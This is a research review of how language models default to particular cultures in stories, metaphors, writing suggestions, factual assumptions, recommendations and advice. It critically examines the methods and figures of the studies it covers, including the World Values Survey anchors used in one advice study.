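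Li and colleagues also looked for signs that a model treats a culture as unusual. One was the word "traditional" or the culture's name, as when a model might have an Italian neighbour eat mushroom risotto but an Albanian one eat "traditional Albanian dishes". Another was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which few Algerians would need. Nearly all of GPT-4's clothing completions for African-Islamic, Central Asian, South Asian and Southeast Asian countries contained "traditional" or the culture's name.

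The pattern isn't a simple split between the West and everyone else. Mistral marked Latin American countries about as rarely as English-speaking and Nordic ones, and marked Eastern European countries more often. The link between foreignness and tradition also appears in longer texts. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) reports that Biased Tales, an earlier dataset of AI-written children's stories, emphasised traditional themes more often than modern ones when the child was non-Western.

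Stories also show what roles models give foreign characters. Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh's *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South* examines stories by five models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. The prompts specified an American in a dominant role, such as a software developer mentoring a new employee, and left the other character's nationality open. The researchers selected about 7,300 stories that mentioned another country. Mexico came up most often (1,345 stories), followed by India (1,098). Indian characters appeared mainly in stories about work. In one, John teaches Deepak, a recent immigrant, coding and American work culture.

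The researchers describe this as a "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, in which the character needs an American's help to fit in. Their counts are weaker evidence of a general bias against poorer countries. Global South countries were not significantly overrepresented among those that appeared at more than twice their share of world population, and Ireland had the second-highest ratio. The selected stories come from a collection of 500,000, so they show what foreign characters tend to do when they appear, but little about how often models include them.

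### Children's stories for 193 nationalities

A model that can name a country's food and clothes might still write the same story for children of every nationality. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) asked models for stories on 35 topics, such as honesty, farm animals and school, for a child of each of 193 nationalities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families wrote more than 370,000 stories in total. All the prompts requested English, because GPT-3.5 otherwise often replied in the main language of the child's country.

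Stories for children of different nationalities differed more from each other than repeated stories for the same nationality did. Some words were frequent in one nationality's stories and rare in the others. For GPT-3.5, these included Oliver, London and Merlin for British children, and Raj, peacock and temple for Indian children. Some choices were dated, such as Hans, Fritz and Gretchen for German children. Others were misplaced, such as Simba and Zuri in the Nigerian list, which come from Swahili, an East African language. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) found similar changes in stories by models that handle both images and text. When the prompt gave a nationality, the stories included words such as jollof, pierogi and local names for grandparents.

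Bhatt and Diaz also tested whether countries with similar values received similar stories. For each country, they ranked the others by how much wording their stories shared with that country's stories, and again by how close their human survey scores were to that country's. The two rankings hardly agreed. The typical correlation was slightly above zero with Hofstede's dimensions and slightly below zero with 249 questions from the World Values Survey.

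They conclude that measures of cultural competence based on surveys do not correlate with those based on everyday tasks. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, since they compared the stories with people's survey answers and never gave the models a survey. Shared wording is also a poor measure of shared values. A child might be rewarded for obeying her grandmother in two stories that have few phrases in common because one is set in Lagos and the other in Seoul.

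Bhatt and colleagues examined plot in their 2026 study, whose method of finding and removing cultural markers is described in the previous section. They kept the 35 topics and added 90 from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral concerns. The new topics, which included corruption and recognition, leave more room for cultural disagreement than topics such as farm animals. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

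The classifier identified the nationality of an intact story almost perfectly. On GPT-4o mini's stories, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. The score fell to the level of guessing when the researchers blanked out the 11% of the vocabulary most strongly associated with each nationality. Blanking out random words reduced it more slowly. The 11% is a share of distinct words, so it doesn't measure how much of a page those words take up.

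A classifier could also fail because the remaining text is garbled, rather than because it is the same for every nationality. The researchers therefore compared pairs of stories on the same topic for different nationalities. For each pair, they divided the number of four-word sequences found in both stories by the number found in either.

| Model | Vocabulary removed | Overlap, full stories | Overlap, markers blanked | Overlap, random words blanked |
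|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 1.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 0.40% |

Removing the markers raised overlap for every model, to 71–89% of the overlap between stories for the same nationality, so little of the shared phrasing was specific to one country. Bhatt and colleagues take this as evidence of a common template and call the pattern "templated localization". The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" appeared in stories for 192.

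This is good evidence of stock phrasing, but weaker evidence of a single plot. Part of the rise in overlap is automatic, because "named Arjun" and "named Timmy" become identical once the names are blank. The comparison with random words also exaggerates the contrast. Blanking random words never reduced the overlap between stories for the same nationality, which suggests the researchers used a different set of words for each nationality. If they blanked "school" in the Indian stories but not in the American ones, phrases containing it would no longer match. Even with the markers gone, two stories shared less than 4% of their four-word sequences, and stories with the same opening can have very different plots.

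The method can also delete the differences it is meant to find, because the markers include more than names and food. For GPT-3.5, "progressive" was a marker of Danish stories and "conservative" of Turkish ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, "apartheid" was a marker of South African stories, and blanking out that word doesn't make a story about apartheid culturally neutral.

Bhatt and colleagues found these words by comparing the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that people have rated for offensiveness. For GPT-4o mini, 61 countries had at least one match, and the matches were offensive on average for 19 of them, mostly in Africa and West Asia. Australia had the highest share of matches, at only 1.9% of its markers. With so few matches, a country's average can depend on one or two words. A match also doesn't show how the story used the word.

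### Is the shared story Western or generic?

Bhatt and colleagues call the template "culturally-agnostic" but warn that such stories may impose Western values. Their data can't show which description is right, because they only compare the models' stories with one another. A story about a child who faces a problem, behaves well and becomes a role model could come from a school reader in India or China as easily as from an American picture book. A prompt that asks for a children's story about honesty also more or less requires a moral lesson.

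Human stories would help to show whether the models' plot template is Western or generic. Researchers could collect children's stories on the same topics by writers in the United States, Nigeria, India and South Korea, then compare their plots with the models'. If the models' plots resembled the American ones most, even when the prompt asked for a story for a Nigerian child, the template would be Western, or at least American. If they were about equally different from all four countries' stories, the template would be better described as generic. The comparison should cover features that vary between cultures, such as whether the child solves the problem alone or asks an elder, and whether a disobedient child ever turns out to be right.

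How much a story reveals also depends on its topic. A story about honesty reveals little, since no culture in the study is likely to encourage children to lie. A story about a girl who wins a scholarship abroad while her father needs her in the family shop would reveal more, because the model would have to put one obligation first. If such prompts didn't specify a nationality, they would also show the model's default, which Bhatt and colleagues didn't test.

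### Metaphors for time, death and family

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." with a culturally grounded metaphor. The prompt specified the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts under each of these six conditions, 600 in total, all in English.

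An embedding model turned each metaphor into a list of 3,072 numbers. The researchers averaged the 20 lists for each condition to find its centre, then measured the distance between centres as one minus their cosine similarity. For India, the comparison amounts to

gap = distance(default, India) − distance(default, United States)

A positive gap means the default lies closer to the United States. The researchers used a permutation test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. A program pools the 20 Indian and 20 American metaphors, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and recalculates the gap. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

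The table shows which country was significantly closer to the default in each comparison. A dash means no significant difference.

| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | — | — | US (p < 0.01) | US (p < 0.001) |
| Death | — | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) |
| Success | Japan (p < 0.05) | — | — | — |
| Family | — | — | — | — |
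| Freedom | — | — | US (p < 0.05) | Brazil (p < 0.05) |

The default was closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons and closer to the other country in two. The other 12 showed no clear difference, including all four for family. The family results don't fit well with the idea that models default to American individualism, because family is where one would most expect to see it. But with only 20 metaphors per condition, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

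Some of the eight significant results deserve more weight than others. If the researchers tested for gaps in both directions, as the table implies, chance alone would produce about two results below 0.05 in 20 comparisons. Three of the eight only just pass that threshold, including both that favour another country. The other five are firmer and all favour the United States, but they concern only time and death.

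The default metaphors for death may have been far from the Indian and Chinese ones because each of those sets mostly repeated one distinctive image, not because the defaults were especially American. Of the 20 Indian metaphors, 17 described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The default metaphors were usually poetic but tied to no particular culture.

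Averaging makes this worse. The average of 20 varied metaphors tends to fall near the middle of the space, while the average of 20 near-copies stays close to the image they repeat. The American and default metaphors were fairly varied for most concepts, which would bring their averages closer together even if they shared no outlook. Chang and colleagues describe the result as "Western defaultism", but the United States was their only Western country. Adding countries such as France and Nigeria would show whether the default is close to the West in general or to any country for which the model writes varied metaphors.

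### When people accept the model's suggestions

Defaults can also enter text that people write themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Some, chosen at random, wrote unaided, while the others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and composed an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

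The prompt for the suggestions gave GPT-4o the topic but no nationality, so its first suggestions directly show its default. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. All but one of the first public figures were Western. Because sushi is Japanese, the food default looks more like what restaurants in a large American city serve than like Western cooking. In a preliminary check, telling GPT-4o to give American suggestions changed its behavior little. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer's text supplied an Indian context.

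Participants didn't always accept these first suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with them, which is nearly the same proportion. Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. The share who picked an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but this difference is too small to mean much in groups of this size.

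The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everyone did. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of assisted ones.

To see which group's writing moved towards the other's, the researchers compared essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other wrote without them. Assisted Indian essays moved towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, while assisted American essays moved towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pull Indian writing towards Western styles. However, the model's text made up an average of 53% of the Indian participants' essays, compared with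 42% of the Americans', which could explain some of the difference. Repeating the experiment with a model whose first suggestions were biryani and Diwali would show whether American writing then moves towards Indian writing.

It is again unclear whether the suggestions made the emails more Western or just more generic. The classifier's accuracy on emails fell from 82.9% to 60% when people wrote with suggestions. Since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed nearly all of the detectable difference. But the most frequent suggestions were phrases such as "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which office workers use in both countries. The Indian and American emails may have converged on standard business English without becoming noticeably more American.

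The essays on Indian subjects lost detail when participants wrote with suggestions. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth", much of which would also suit Christmas. Participants without suggestions explained how people in Malabar cook biryani and what they serve with it, while those with suggestions praised its rich flavours and spices. Counting festivals and dishes would miss this loss of detail, because all of these essays would be coded as Indian.

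## Which places and products do models assume when none is named?

A factual question, like a story prompt, can leave the place unspecified. *Location Not Found*, the source of the earlier example about the legal drinking age, reports how 32 models answered 44 such questions in 12 languages. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers measured the lean towards the United States as a difference:

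US bias = share of answers containing the American fact − share expected by chance

The second term allows for coincidental matches, such as the drinking age of 21 in both the United States and Indonesia. In the 11 languages other than English, the American fact appeared in 50% of answers against an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. Bias in individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4). Answers also favoured large countries over smaller ones that share their language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish.

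The 50% figure overstates how often models assumed the user was American, because an answer counts if the American fact appears anywhere in it. On average, 17.5% of answers gave a correct local fact and added the American one, while 6.5% gave only the American one. A model that hedged by listing several countries' rules, including the American one, would also score as biased.

### Choosing a country for a cultural question

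Questions about culture produced a different favourite, Japan. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduced a dataset called CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). It covers 66 topics with 20 questions each, 1,320 in total, including "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?" GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental references to places. They then produced versions in 23 more languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Hausa and Basque.

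Each prompt had the placeholder "in region/place" where a country would normally be named, and ended with "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A model asked what values shape family life therefore had to choose a place and answer about it. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered the full set of prompts in every language. Four were American (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash), two Chinese (Qwen3-Next 80B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp), one French (Magistral Small) and one Canadian (Command R).

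For each answer, the LLM judge GPT-4o mini listed up to five places that the answer mentioned or clearly implied. The researchers checked 264 of its outputs in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque and found 98% of them correct. They didn't check the other 20 languages.

The language of the prompt mattered most. About 66% of references were to a country where that language is official, rising to 83% in Assamese. The figure was only 31% in English, although English is official in dozens of countries. The table shows the ten highest English counts among the 12 countries with published figures. An answer can mention more than one country.

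| Country | Mentions in 10,560 English answers | Per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,893 | 27.4 |
| United States | 2,028 | 19.2 |
| India | 695 | 6.6 |
| China | 367 | 3.5 |
| United Kingdom | 323 | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 314 | 3.0 |
| Mexico | 309 | 2.9 |
| Germany | 277 | 2.6 |
| France | 265 | 2.5 |
| Italy | 223 | 2.1 |

The United States and the four European countries together received 29.5 mentions per 100 answers, barely more than Japan alone. This is some evidence against the claim that models default to the West, at least when the question is about culture and the model has to name a place.

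The paper's data don't fully support its title. Excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, Japan led the United States in mentions for five of the eight models, tied for Gemini, and trailed for GPT-4o mini and Command R. Japan and the United States each led in 11 of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese. Japan's leads came in Chinese, Spanish, French, German and Russian, among others. The United States led in nine of the 11 languages with the least text on the web, often by a few dozen mentions.

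The rankings also varied by subject. Japan was among the top two countries in nine of the 11 broad subject areas, but ranked third or fourth for politics and history. The United States ranked first for geography and the economy.

### When the preference for Japan appears in training

Developers first train a model to continue text from a vast collection, which produces a base model. They then train it on example answers to instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and usually adjust it further. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their finished versions, using the English questions. They also tested OLMo models, whose developers publish the version from immediately after supervised fine-tuning.

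| Model | Japan: base | Japan: fine-tuned | Japan: finished | US: base | US: fine-tuned | US: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 148 | — | 341 | 299 | — | 343 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The researchers write that this later training sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States. Their counts support this for Japan, which gained in all eight pairs, but not for the United States, which gained in four and fell in four. Base models also gave more unusable answers, an average of 243 out of 1,320, compared with 13 for finished models. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

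In the OLMo models, most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Japan gained most in three of them, but the United States gained most in OLMo 2 7B, so fine-tuning doesn't always favour Japan. The example answers used in fine-tuning probably matter, but nobody has yet traced the preference to particular ones.

The comparison is complicated because the base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples whose answers begin by choosing a country. When the researchers gave this prompt to three finished OLMo models, Japan and the United States still came up often. *Location Not Found* also reports a stronger US bias in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Both sets of results therefore suggest that the later stages of training contribute to the bias, although they differ on which country is favored.

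The disagreement may come from differences between the prompts. A question about the tax year requires the model to guess where the user is, while "Choose yourself the place" requires only an example. Japan is a good example because its crafts, festivals and etiquette are well documented and interest many foreigners. A travel writer with the same freedom might choose it too. CROQ has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether models pick Japan more often than people would.

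### Recommending people, products and works

Without specifying a country, Kumar and Mhatre (2025), in *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, asked models to "Name 3 specific examples" of 44 kinds of thing, such as people, products, organisations, buildings and works of art. They tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, and asked each question three times. GPT-5 then assigned each example to a country, classifying *Breaking Bad* as American and the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar as Indian.

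They scored each country on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) it is. To put the five components on one scale, they used the values at the 10th and 90th percentiles:

component = (raw value − P10) / (P90 − P10)

An answer's score is the average score of the countries its three examples come from. Only the lowest-scoring of a model's three attempts counts, so the results reflect its most diverse attempt and understate how skewed a typical one is.

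When models were given no further instructions, the overall result was 79.8%. Under Kumar and Mhatre's formula, this would be an average score, but their overall percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 440 (44 questions times ten models). So the 79.8% is probably the share of those 440 cases in which even the most diverse attempt counted as WEIRD, by a cut-off they don't give.

Asking for "demographically diverse examples" reduced the figure to 57.7%. The best prompt also told the model to think about how to avoid bias, which reduced it to 52.5%. Adding a warning about discrimination and its legal consequences to the request for diversity worked worst, at 68.9%. That warning told the model not to let demographic characteristics influence its output, which somewhat contradicts the request for diversity.

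Products were the most skewed category, at 100% without instructions and 90% with the best prompt. The figure for people fell from 92.2% to 67.8%, and the figure for organisations fell from 86.7% to 70%. Places and events were the least skewed without instructions and also improved a lot, perhaps because a model can easily vary the country when the country is part of what the user wants.

Prompting seems to have added more countries to the answers without greatly reducing the number of examples from the United States, the most common country. The number of countries rose from 78 to 101, with many more Indian and Chinese examples, while the number of American examples fell only from 348 to 323.

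These figures show a skew towards rich democracies, which isn't quite the same as a Western default. Japan would do well on four of the five WEIRD components, so a list of Japanese cars and game consoles could look quite WEIRD. The figures also lack a human baseline. An accurate list of airliners will consist mostly of products from the United States and France, and a shopper in Lagos might well name the same phones as a model. A fairer test would compare the models' examples with examples from people in several countries.

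### What turns up in ordinary text

Asking for a list or telling a model to choose a place draws attention to the choice. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what models mention in passing. Neutral prompts asked for about 50 words on a subject such as "a person having dinner", with equivalents for drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Other prompts gave the person a nationality or a typical national name. Seven models wrote 500 texts for each prompt, in 13 languages.

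GPT-4o mini extracted the relevant items from each text, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each thing a single identifier across languages. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German edition, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, therefore count as the same book. When a name was ambiguous, the program kept only entries of the right kind, so that the fruit wouldn't match a film called *Lemon*. Wikidata also supplied each item's country of origin.

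The researchers then calculated four metrics:

- Granularity is how specific the items are on average. In the example below, a book title scores 1 and a genre 0.
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Culture specificity is the share of items from the country in question.
- Culture consensus is the overlap between two languages, meaning the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

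Zhao and colleagues illustrate them with texts about an American reading a favourite book, three in each of three languages:

| Prompt language | Items mentioned | Granularity | Diversity | Specificity (US) | Consensus with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | *To Kill a Mockingbird* (twice), *The Great Gatsby* | 1 | 2 | 1 | — |
| German | *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea*, *The Hobbit* | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
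| Chinese | *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice*, science fiction | 0.67 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The values here follow the definitions. The researchers' illustration gives 0.33 for Chinese specificity and 0.5 for consensus, but those values don't match the books they list.

When asked in English about an American's favourite book, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. A count of countries would correctly record these texts as American but would not show how narrow their picture of America is.

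When Llama 3.1 8B wrote in English from neutral prompts, 3.8% of the items it mentioned were Italian, 0.8% Mexican, 0.4% American and 0.3% Chinese. The other 95% or so came from none of the 19 countries in the study or had no recorded origin, much like the generic plots and emails in the previous section. When the model wrote in Japanese, 8.9% of items were Japanese, and in Turkish, 5.6% were Turkish, so the language added some local items but not many.

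None of the items in those neutral English texts was Japanese. Yet the same model mentioned Japan 407 times in its 1,320 English answers to CROQ, slightly more often than the United States. The topics differ, but the contrast suggests that this model tends to choose Japan when it has to name a country, without using Japan as the default setting when it doesn't have to name one.

### Western words in Arabic sentences

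An older line of research tests what models expect in a sentence where the culture is already clear. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected Arabic posts from Twitter and removed one word or name from each. In 250 of the resulting prompts, only something Arab would fit, as in a boast about Arab cooking that ends "today I made ____". Another 378 were neutral. They also compiled 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, cities and other items to fill the blanks.

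The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of all pairings of an Arab item with a Western one in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability. A model that used the Arab context should score near 0%, and one with no preference would score 50%. On prompts with an Arab context, the 16 models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several trained only on Arabic, mostly scored between 40% and 60%. They scored about the same on neutral prompts.

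Scores on either side of 50% look more like indifference than the preference for Western items that Naous and colleagues describe. The clearer failure is that the Arab context made so little difference. They found a plausible source of Western content even in the models trained only on Arabic. Of the six collections of Arabic training text they examined, Wikipedia was the most Western-centred, because many of its Arabic articles are about Western subjects.

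Later work complicates the cultural explanation. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) translated the items and sentences and found that models adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic, except for food and drink. They also asked models to identify the item mentioned in a passage. Llama 3.3 70B identified 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones in Arabic, compared with 99% of Arab places and nearly 100% of Western ones in English.

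Part of the problem is that some Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" has no other meaning. Models did worst on Arab names with this kind of ambiguity, particularly when the software that splits text into units treated the name as a single unit. A low probability for makloube may therefore reflect the word's ambiguity more than any preference for Italian food.

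Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, repeated the test in nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Urdu. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in sentences that only suited a local item, the models preferred the Western one in 30–40% of pairings in most cases, and they did so slightly more often in neutral sentences. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

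Neutral sentences have no obviously correct score. According to the 2023 paper, Arabic speakers who live outside the Arab world may prefer a model that reflects where they live.

### Mentioning a culture and sharing its values

All these projects count mentions of countries or of things that come from them, so they measure symbols, not values. If a model answers CROQ's question about family life by choosing Japan and explaining that children there feel a duty to their parents, that shows what the model associates with Japan. The same model might tell the next user to take a job abroad and let her parents manage, and CROQ would not detect it. Zhao and colleagues say they did not design their own method to evaluate values or moral reasoning.

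There is some evidence that models can default to Japan without representing its values accurately. Daryani and colleagues' value-map tests, described in the first section, used newer models from four of the developers in CROQ. Japan was among the five countries whose values those models reproduced least accurately, even when the prompt named it.

Models sometimes also follow a country's norm without mentioning the country. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 everyday tasks to six models from 2024 or earlier and to 100 people in the United States. One task was to calculate a restaurant bill with a tip. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human participants added nearly 20% on average, while GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10%. A 20% tip is normal in Chicago but unusual in Tokyo, yet a program that searches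 for cultural markers would find none in the bill's total.

Another task was to buy a fruit basket. Three-quarters of the Americans paid 11% more to buy it from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. Because this task forced a trade-off, it reveals more about the models' priorities than a list of famous dishes can.

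## Whose norms do advice and moral judgement follow?

Giving advice can involve the same kind of trade-off as the fruit basket, but with far more at stake. Suppose a woman's husband and both their families want her to give up her job after the wedding, and she asks a chatbot what to do. Any answer will give some weight to her wishes and some to theirs.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, on this dilemma and nine others. The study concludes that all three give Western, individualist advice, even to people from societies that put family and community first. It is the most direct test so far of cultural defaults in advice, but its measure of local values is seriously flawed.

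### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Besides the woman's career, the dilemmas concern:

- leaving a degree that the asker's parents chose and paid for
- telling a manager that a decision is wrong
- refusing a match that the family has arranged
- ending an unhappy marriage when there are young children
- taking a job abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents
- seeing a therapist when the family considers it shameful
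- missing a religious event for a professional one
- questioning a doctor's prescription
- reporting a relative who is harming other people

The countries were Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. To separate the effect of language from the effect of knowing the user's country, Jeripity Venkata used four conditions:

1. English, with no country named (United States only)
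2. the country's main language, with no country named
3. the main language, plus a sentence such as "I am from India"
4. English, plus the same sentence

The sentence describes the user, so this method differs from cultural prompting, which tells the model what role to play. Three models each answered ten dilemmas for nine countries in three conditions, giving 810 replies. The American condition added 30, for a total of 840.

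Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted an anchor, a number from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey that was meant to place the country's own values on the same scale:

gap = judges' average rating − survey anchor

A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the country's people. The average gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan. Jeripity Venkata takes the Japanese result as a sign that models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

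Among the dilemmas, the gap was largest for the woman's career (+1.85), the arranged match (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44). Only the dilemma about the manager had a clearly negative gap (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata describes this as deference to institutions at work and attributes it to the tone of human-resources guides and management forums.

### Do the anchors measure local values?

Each dilemma's anchor comes from one survey question, which the study identifies by its code. In the official World Values Survey questionnaire, four of the five codes belong to questions on other subjects.

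| Code | Subject according to the study | Subject in the official questionnaire | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government | Degree, manager, doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Woman's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Job abroad, reporting a relative |
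| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in one's life | Therapist, religious event |

The published data files use the same numbering. The catalogue entry for the American data labels Q71 as confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024), and the entry for the German data labels Q75 as confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023).

The anchors suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, rather than just misprinting the codes. If Q45 were about divorce, Indians (2.39) would accept it more readily than Americans (2.10). If Q75 were about gender roles, Germans (2.09) would be more traditional than Nigerians (2.40). The Q31 anchors, however, are plausible for a question about women in business, with Germany at the maximum of 5.00 and Nigeria at 1.61.

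When the woman asks whether to keep her job, the study apparently compares the advice with how much people in her country trust universities. Mexico ranks almost as individualist as Germany overall, largely because it scores 5.00 on the question about trust in government.

The study did include a check on its choice of questions. GPT-4o independently matched the dilemmas to the five variables and agreed fairly well with the author (Cohen's κ of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This tests whether gender roles are a suitable subject for the dilemma about the woman's career, but not whether Q75 is about gender roles.

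The anchors also appear to be scaled differently from how the study describes. The study says it converted each national average to the 1–5 scale using the lowest and highest answers the question allows. But each of the five questions has at least one country at exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which would require every respondent in that country to give the same extreme answer. Japan's 5.00 on Q6 would mean that every Japanese respondent called religion "not at all important", and China's 1.00 on Q71 would mean that every Chinese respondent had a great deal of confidence in the government. The conversion much more likely gave 1 to the country with the lowest average and 5 to the one with the highest, probably among more countries than these ten.

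The difference matters because the judges' scale isn't relative in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that national averages on a three-point question run from 1.2 to 2.4. The top country would get an anchor of 3.8 if the scaling used the question's own endpoints, and 5 if it used the range across countries. Advice rated 3.7 would be 0.1 points "more collectivist" than that country's people in the first case and 1.3 points in the second. Japan has an anchor of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so its negative gap could easily come from the scaling. Nigeria has anchors of 1.00 or 1.09 for four, which would inflate its positive gap.

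The size of the average gap, the ranking of countries by gap and the Japan reversal therefore don't show how far the advice is from local values. A better comparison would be easy to make, since Jeripity Venkata has released the replies and ratings, and the same survey includes questions on whether divorce is justifiable (Q185), whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (Q38), and whether it causes problems if a woman earns more than her husband (Q35). Whether advice should match national averages at all is a separate question.

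### What the ratings show without the anchors

The study reports the judges' ratings, which don't depend on the anchors, for each country and condition. The last two columns of the table below show the average anchor over the ten dilemmas and the resulting gap.

| Country | Main language, no country named | Main language, country named | English, country named | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
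| United States | 4.23 | — | — | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.11 | −0.4 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
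| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.22 | +0.8 |

The average rating was 3.81, so the judges considered the advice individualist on the whole. India was the exception, with replies averaging 3.04, almost exactly the "balanced" midpoint. The study still lists India and Nigeria as having the largest gaps, but its own figures show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil.

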